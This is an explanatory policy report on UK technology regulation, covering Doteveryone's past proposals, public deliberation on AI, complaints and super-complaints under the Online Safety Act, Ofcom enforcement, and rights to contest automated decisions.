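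The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The committee had promised to assess the Bill during its inquiry. Its report, published a month after ministers tabled the clause, still listed access to models among the gaps, so the committee evidently did not think the clause would be enough.

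### Data for outside researchers

In online safety, Parliament has gone further towards what Doteveryone wanted. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom compel the services it regulates to supply information, including for its own research. Doteveryone proposed a similar power for the Office, but over a wider range of companies.

Researchers outside Ofcom have less access to companies' data. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers studying online safety. Ministers had not made these regulations by the end of 2025, and until they do, researchers depend on what companies choose to release. In the EU, by contrast, researchers vetted by national regulators have been able since October 2025 to request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society.

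Even a complete British scheme would leave out much of what interested Doteveryone. An academic might use it to study how a social network recommends posts about self-harm, but not how a bank prices mortgages, because that is not an online safety question.

### Surveys, and decisions the public can shape

A survey records what people think at the time. In deliberation, a smaller group spends hours or days hearing evidence and arguing before reaching a view. This takes more time and money per person but suits hard choices better, and it can shape a decision if the decision-makers have agreed to listen.

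The UK has plenty of surveys of public opinion on AI. The CDEI began a regular tracker of attitudes to data and AI in 2021, and the science department continued it. The tracker covers more than 4,000 adults online and, like Doteveryone's first survey, a smaller group by telephone. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published their own survey of about 3,500 people. In that survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier.

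None of this has visibly changed the government's position on an AI bill. In a Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer called for public engagement and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". In October Narayan still said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported.

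Ministers can fairly answer that survey respondents lose nothing by favouring more law. Few surveys include questions about what people would give up for it. Doteveryone's 2020 survey did, but it predates ChatGPT. In a deliberative exercise, people could properly weigh the present trade-off between delaying new models and accepting the risks.

Public deliberation has changed policy at least once, on a small scale. In 2021 the CDEI and the Cabinet Office's digital team hired BritainThinks, the firm behind Doteveryone's first survey, to work with a few dozen members of the public over several weeks on how public bodies should explain their use of algorithms. The participants wanted a short, plain account for everyone and a fuller one for experts and journalists. That November the government published a transparency standard with those two tiers, and in 2024 it made the standard mandatory for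 central departments, though they were slow to publish their records. The participants had a say only in how government should describe its algorithms, not in whether it should use them.

Public deliberation can achieve less where government has made no such commitment. During the Bletchley summit, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together eleven members of the public, who followed the events around the summit and wrote recommendations. Ministers had not commissioned the panel and did not have to respond to its recommendations.

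Rachel Coldicutt, Doteveryone's former chief executive, had described this problem in evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2021. The DRCF's members had told peers they planned horizon scanning with significant public engagement, which they did not define. When a peer asked how the results should inform policy, Coldicutt replied that there was already "quite a lot of theatre of public engagement" and not much accountability over time. She said officials tended to ask the questions that interested legislators, while most people did not want to think about how their phones worked. She added that government often released consultations in clusters, so people outside Parliament easily missed them. Coldicutt was by then a non-executive director of Ofcom, but said she was not speaking for it.

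Her evidence shows a weakness in the plan she had helped to write three years earlier. Doteveryone wanted constant consultation but said little about what should happen if regulators heard the public's views and ignored them. It could easily have added a duty for regulators to publish a reply and to report a year later on what had changed.

She told the committee that she doubted whether general artificial intelligence was possible, and that a huge industry existed to make people believe it was. That doubt has lasted less well than some of her other evidence, since five years later AISI was warning the Prime Minister about systems that help to build their own successors. She also urged peers to start from housing, transport and healthcare and ask what technology was doing there, and that work still has no institution like AISI.

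Sally Sfeir-Tait, a technology executive and former financial regulator who gave evidence beside her, argued for leaving more to experts. She said people accept that financial regulators deal with detail most of the public never looks at, and that digital regulation could work similarly. Her argument clearly holds for much of AISI's work. A citizens' panel would add little to the design of a test for biological weapons knowledge, and AISI could not safely show the panel all the results.

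Experts can estimate how likely a harm is, but their training does not equip them to decide how much of it other people should accept, or in exchange for what. The first gap the Commons committee lists is that the UK has never defined which harms from AI are acceptable. The committee wants the government to make that decision, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, innovation and academic institutions. Doteveryone wanted to put the same kind of question to the public directly. Burnham's guardrails would have developers tell the public about the risks they know of, but would not give people a part in deciding which risks to accept.

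## Can people get redress when technology harms them?

People in the UK have legal rights against companies whose technology harms them, but they usually have to find the right law, gather the evidence and bring the case themselves. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to run complaints procedures but provides no ombudsman for people whose complaints are rejected. It also lets certain organisations bring super-complaints to Ofcom about problems affecting many people, but none had done so by July 2026.

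### How Doteveryone changed its mind

In October 2018 Doteveryone expected companies to deal with most complaints themselves, because no public body could handle them all. It cited research for Ofcom and the ICO estimating that 45% of UK adults had experienced some form of online harm. The Office would set standards for handling complaints and audit companies against them, for example by testing whether an AI tool recognised abusive images. According to Open Rights Group's commentary on the October report, companies would report to the Office twice a year and prominently display the rating it gave them.

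If a company failed to settle a complaint, the Office would arrange mediation, through an existing ombudsman where the sector had one. Industry would pay for the mediation, which would give companies a reason to settle earlier. Doteveryone also wanted the Office to have power to act against companies that ignored its decisions, because businesses took part in only 6% of cases when ombudsman schemes were voluntary. Where a problem had hurt many people, any remedy offered to one would be available to all.

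By July 2019 Doteveryone had turned against the ombudsman model. The government had published its Online Harms White Paper that April, proposing a regulator to enforce a duty of care on online services. Doteveryone's response, *The Online Harms White Paper* (2019), argued that ombudsmen mainly served people with money, time and social connections, and were too slow for online disputes. Doteveryone asked the government to consult again on what should replace them.

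The white paper had also raised the idea of super-complaints. Doteveryone supported them in principle but doubted that charities could bring them. In consumer markets, Which? and Citizens Advice are well known and have experienced staff, but no body of similar capacity existed for other online harms. Doteveryone therefore wanted the regulator to act as though it had received a super-complaint whenever a harm affected many people, by imposing heavier penalties and making companies warn their users. It also proposed a "societal harms unit" of social scientists, engineers and data scientists to look for problems that individuals could not see, such as political messages aimed at shifting their votes. This was a sensible correction to the 2018 plan, because a system that relies on complaints will miss harms that people do not notice.

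*Better Redress for the Digital Age* (Massey, Pope and colleagues, 2020), published in the month Doteveryone closed, went back to relying on charities, provided they had enough money and technical help. It found nearly 100 organisations working on online harms, many of them young and little known. Some of these could become super-complainants. They would also collect disputes that companies had failed to settle, and pass on to the regulator any that formed a pattern or might set a precedent. A person whose complaint had no wider interest would still have had nowhere to take it.

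### Process before outcome

The May 2020 plan drew on Doteveryone's survey from earlier that year, in which 26% of the public said they had reported a problem online and nothing had happened. Only 34% knew where to go for help. The 26% figure suggests that complaints commonly failed, but it doesn't show how often, because it is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who had never complained.

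In interviews and discussions with the public, some people said they complained to vent their frustration or regain trust in a service, and many hoped to spare others the same trouble. They disliked being left without news. Massey and colleagues concluded that good redress online was more about the process than the outcome, partly because many services are free and the harm often has no obvious price.

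Doteveryone set out seven principles for the regulator to enforce. Complaints systems should be as well designed as the rest of the service, easy to find at the point where problems occur, and short and simple. Companies should keep people informed at every step, direct them to the right organisation if they have come to the wrong one, and keep records that a regulator can audit. The last principle was proportionality, so that small firms would not carry the same burden as the largest platforms.

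The argument about price is stronger for abuse or misinformation than for Doteveryone's mortgage customer, who would want any overpayment back. A company could answer that customer politely and on time and still refuse a refund. Massey and colleagues wanted complainants to be able to escalate their cases, but said much less about who could overturn a company's decision.

Doteveryone also built a prototype Online Resolution Service with Resolver, a company that helps consumers complain. Users answered eight questions, and the service explained their rights and directed their complaint to the company, a regulator or the police. It was meant to email users a few weeks later to ask whether the problem had been solved, and to give charities statistics they could use in super-complaints. The design dealt well with the confusion the survey had found. The team did little testing with businesses because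 Covid left them able to speak to only one small company, though they also consulted four bodies representing such firms. A referral service would not have made companies give better answers, but its follow-up emails could have shown which companies gave bad ones. Doteveryone asked the government to fund a team to develop the service.

### The duty of care and the Act

The duty of care came from William Perrin and Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, who developed it with Carnegie UK from early 2018. They compared it to the duty that employers have had since 1974 to keep workplaces safe. Parliament would set the objective of reducing foreseeable harm, and companies would work out how to meet it. Carnegie UK Trust's *Tackling Online Abuse* (2021) describes the white paper's version as a variant of Perrin and Woods's model. Doteveryone supported the idea and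 said its own research had contributed to the white paper.

In the Act, Parliament passed a series of narrower duties instead of the single general duty they wanted. Woodhouse (2026) sums these up in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, as keeping all users safe from illegal content and under-18s safe from harmful content as well. Services must assess these risks, take proportionate steps to reduce them, and remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it.

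The complaints duties are closer to what Doteveryone proposed. A platform's complaints procedure must be easy to use, including for children, and must lead to appropriate action. People can complain about illegal content or a platform's failure to meet its duties, and users can complain if the platform removes their posts or suspends their accounts. These duties cover several of the seven principles, but a platform need not help people find the right organisation if their problem is with someone else.

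After that, the user has few options. Ofcom collects complaints as evidence of wider problems, but it cannot investigate individual cases or order a platform to remove or restore a post (*Online safety super-complaints*, 2026). The Act does not require platforms to use independent dispute resolution, though it lets ministers impose that duty on the largest ones. Until July 2025, older rules required video-sharing platforms based in the UK to have an impartial procedure for disputes with users, so some users now have less protection in this respect. A user may be able to sue a platform for breaking its own terms, but few people would go to court over a deleted post.

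### Super-complaints that nobody has made

Section 169 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows an eligible organisation to complain to Ofcom about a service's features or conduct. The organisation must show a risk of significant harm, a significant effect on lawful free expression, or another significant adverse impact on users or the public. A complaint about a single company must be particularly important or concern a particularly large number of people.

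The detailed rules took effect on 31 December 2025. Organisations must be independent of the services they complain about and regularly contribute as experts to public discussion of online safety. Ofcom decides within 30 days whether an organisation is eligible, and usually answers the complaint within another 90. Each organisation can bring only one complaint every six months, and ministers made the eligibility rules broader and simpler after consultation, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Government details Online Safety Act super-complaints mechanism to tackle systemic failings* (2025).

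Ofcom confirmed in a reply dated 16 July, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it had not received any super-complaints. Doteveryone's 2019 response gave reason to expect this, since the rules set out who may complain and how but do not provide the money that charities might need to do it. Six months is a short time, though, and a group that can complain only twice a year may want to prepare carefully. Campaigners also have other ways to reach Ofcom. An opinion article published by LBC says new evidence from the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, helped push Ofcom to act in a case where it had considered scaling back its investigation. If informal pressure works, charities may see little reason to make a super-complaint.

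### Enforcement so far

Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their global revenue, as IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports. It has mostly fined smaller firms, including AVS Group, a pornography company it fined £1 million in December 2025 for inadequate age checks. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after people used the platform's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. X has begun to send Ofcom quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag, and submitted the first by October, according to Ofcom (2026). These reports resemble the regular audit of complaints handling that Doteveryone proposed, but they cover only one company and two kinds of content.

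Nine months after the Act's duties to protect children took effect, Ofcom found no significant change in how much harmful content they encountered, as peers noted in *The Online Safety Act* (2026), a transcript of evidence to the Communications and Digital Committee. In his blog post *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026), the lawyer Graham Smith quotes Ofcom as saying it moves at this pace because it has to consult, gather robust evidence, respect human rights law and hear companies' side. Smith thinks such delay was always likely because the regulator had to write and consult on dozens of documents. The government now also plans to ban under-16s from social media, which may prevent some harm but gives no redress to those already harmed.

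### What became of Doteveryone's demands

In its 2019 response, Doteveryone asked the government to include economic harm, because scams were among people's greatest worries and often spread alongside other harmful content. In 2021, Carnegie complained that the draft Bill still left out most fraud. The final Act requires platforms to tackle fraudulent posts and the largest services to act against fraudulent adverts, but its general definition of harm still covers only physical and psychological harm. Consumer law and the CMA therefore deal with subscriptions that are deliberately hard to cancel.

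Doteveryone also wanted codes of practice to cover company processes, such as design and complaints handling, instead of having one code for each type of harm. Ofcom's codes largely work this way, with measures on governance, moderation, complaints and the systems that recommend content, although they are still divided between illegal content and the protection of children. A company that follows the recommended measures counts as having met its duties, which gives firms certainty but less reason to deal with risks the codes do not yet cover.

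Doteveryone strongly opposed giving ministers approval over any codes, arguing that a regulator dealing with contested questions of speech needed to be independent. Carnegie also thought the draft Bill gave ministers too much power. The Act still gives ministers power over the codes. Ofcom writes them and submits them to the Secretary of State, who can direct changes on limited grounds, including national security, before Parliament considers them. Ofcom submitted its latest amendments on 16 November 2026, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026).

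### The free-expression objection

Open Rights Group's *Response to Consultation on the Online Harms White Paper* (2019) argued that a duty of care was a poor fit for speech. A bar must keep its floor clear of trip hazards, but it is not normally responsible for what one customer says to another. Online disputes also often involve two users who each see themselves as the victim, and a platform would owe a duty to both. A vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to monitor more and delete lawful posts to be safe.

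It objected to the Office for a different reason. Mediation suits two parties who both want a settlement, but many complaints about social media are between users, with the platform in the middle. If the Office enforced a platform's rules, a state body would be restricting legal speech. Governments could then press platforms to tighten their rules, which the Office would enforce.

Carnegie replied that companies control how their services spread what people say, through recommendations, prompts to share and the targeting of content, and that regulation could deal with those choices without judging each post. This argument is strong, and Open Rights Group largely shared it. The group also wanted regulation to concentrate on how companies distribute content, moderate it and treat complaints. Carnegie added that British regulators had for decades decided what counted as harmful in broadcasting,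 and that the courts had accepted Ofcom's approach. The comparison is imperfect, since a broadcaster chooses its programmes and a platform hosts millions of amateurs.

The government promised safeguards for free expression, and in 2022 ministers dropped the Bill's duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. The Act requires platforms to consider free expression and lets users challenge removals. Smith reports that critics still complain about the over-removal of posts and the effect on small, low-risk forums. The lack of an independent appeal makes over-removal worse, because someone whose lawful post is removed must ask the company that removed it to reconsider.

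Doteveryone agreed with Open Rights Group on private messages, writing that a duty of care must never require companies to access encrypted communications. The Act nevertheless lets Ofcom require companies to use accredited technology to detect child abuse material in private messages. Ministers have said Ofcom will require this only if it is technically feasible.

### Contesting a decision made by AI

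The 2023 AI white paper included contestability and redress among its principles, so that people could challenge harmful decisions by AI systems. It also said that the initial approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. The rights people can enforce in December 2026 therefore come from other laws, mainly those on data protection, equality and consumer rights. These laws can work well in sectors where people already have somewhere to complain. For example, Doteveryone's mortgage customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a lender to pay compensation.

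Data protection law has the most direct rules on automated decisions, and Parliament loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Before the changes took effect in February 2026, an organisation could leave a decision with serious effects entirely to a machine only if the decision was necessary for a contract, specifically authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Organisations can now generally do so without meeting any of these conditions, but they must tell people about the decision, let them put their case, and give them a way to contest it and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

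The change shifts the burden from the organisation to the person affected. Someone who knows about a decision and has the energy to challenge it may do as well as before, but others lose the protection of a rule that restricted such decisions at the outset. The rights also don't apply if a human was meaningfully involved, which an outsider will find hard to judge. But the same Act improved complaints handling by requiring organisations, since June 2026, to give people a way to complain about the use of their data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

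Collective claims over data are harder. Doteveryone's *Seeking redress in the online world*, a summary of its 2019 evidence review, presented Richard Lloyd's case against Google on behalf of millions of iPhone users as a model of what collective redress could achieve. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the case, ruling that Lloyd could not claim damages for everyone without showing what each person had suffered.

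The Online Safety Act covers only some chatbots. According to Ofcom's 2024 guidance, it applies if a chatbot lets users share its output with each other, searches several websites, or can produce pornography. A chatbot that only answers one person may not be covered. This gap is important because eight in ten UK children use chatbots, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). In February 2026 ministers said they would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content, using the Bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Those duties would still not help someone who lost money by following a chatbot's bad but legal advice.

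### An advert that older people never see

One example Doteveryone gave in 2018 was job adverts targeted in ways that discriminate against older people. Suppose an employer advertises for an office manager on a social network and asks the network to show the advert only to people aged 25 to 45. A 58-year-old woman looking for such a job never sees it, and hears about it later from a younger friend.

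Under the 2018 plan she would complain to the social network, which would have to meet the Office's standards when it replied. If the network dismissed her complaint, the case would go to mediation. Recruitment has no ombudsman, so the Office would probably handle the case and could examine the targeting for bias. If it found bias, it would help others affected to act together, and any remedy the network offered her would also be open to them. It could also alert the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The plan was vague about what she would receive. An apology and a change to the targeting seem more likely than money, and the Office could not rule that the employer had broken the law.

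Current law offers her a stronger remedy. The Equality Act 2010 covers how employers arrange recruitment as well as whom they hire. She would first contact Acas, the public conciliation service, which would offer free help to settle the dispute. If that failed, she could take the employer to an employment tribunal for compensation. She would have to show that she really wanted such a job. If her evidence pointed to discrimination, the employer would have to disprove it. Even so, the employer might win by arguing that the age limit was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The law allows this defence for direct discrimination by age but not by race or sex.

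Her case against the social network is weaker. She can ask for the data it holds about her, but this is unlikely to include a list of adverts it did not show her. The new rights over automated decisions apply only if the decision had a serious effect on her, and the network would surely argue that missing one advert was not serious. The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content do not help either, because they concern criminal offences and discrimination in recruitment is a civil wrong.

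A tribunal would compensate only her. The equality commission could help other older job seekers by investigating the employer or going to court, if it chose to spend its limited budget that way. A charity for older people could also try a super-complaint, since section 169 covers any significant adverse impact on a particular group. Ofcom would have to respond, but it could not order compensation, and it has no general power to enforce equality law against a platform.

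All of this depends on somebody discovering the advert. The Office would have helped most with that, especially with the investigators Doteveryone added to its plans in 2019. Outside groups can sometimes do the same work. In 2021 the campaign group Global Witness bought job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex, found that 96% of the people shown the one for mechanics were men, and took its findings to the equality commission. A job seeker could not have discovered this while looking for work, because she cannot see who else is shown an advert.
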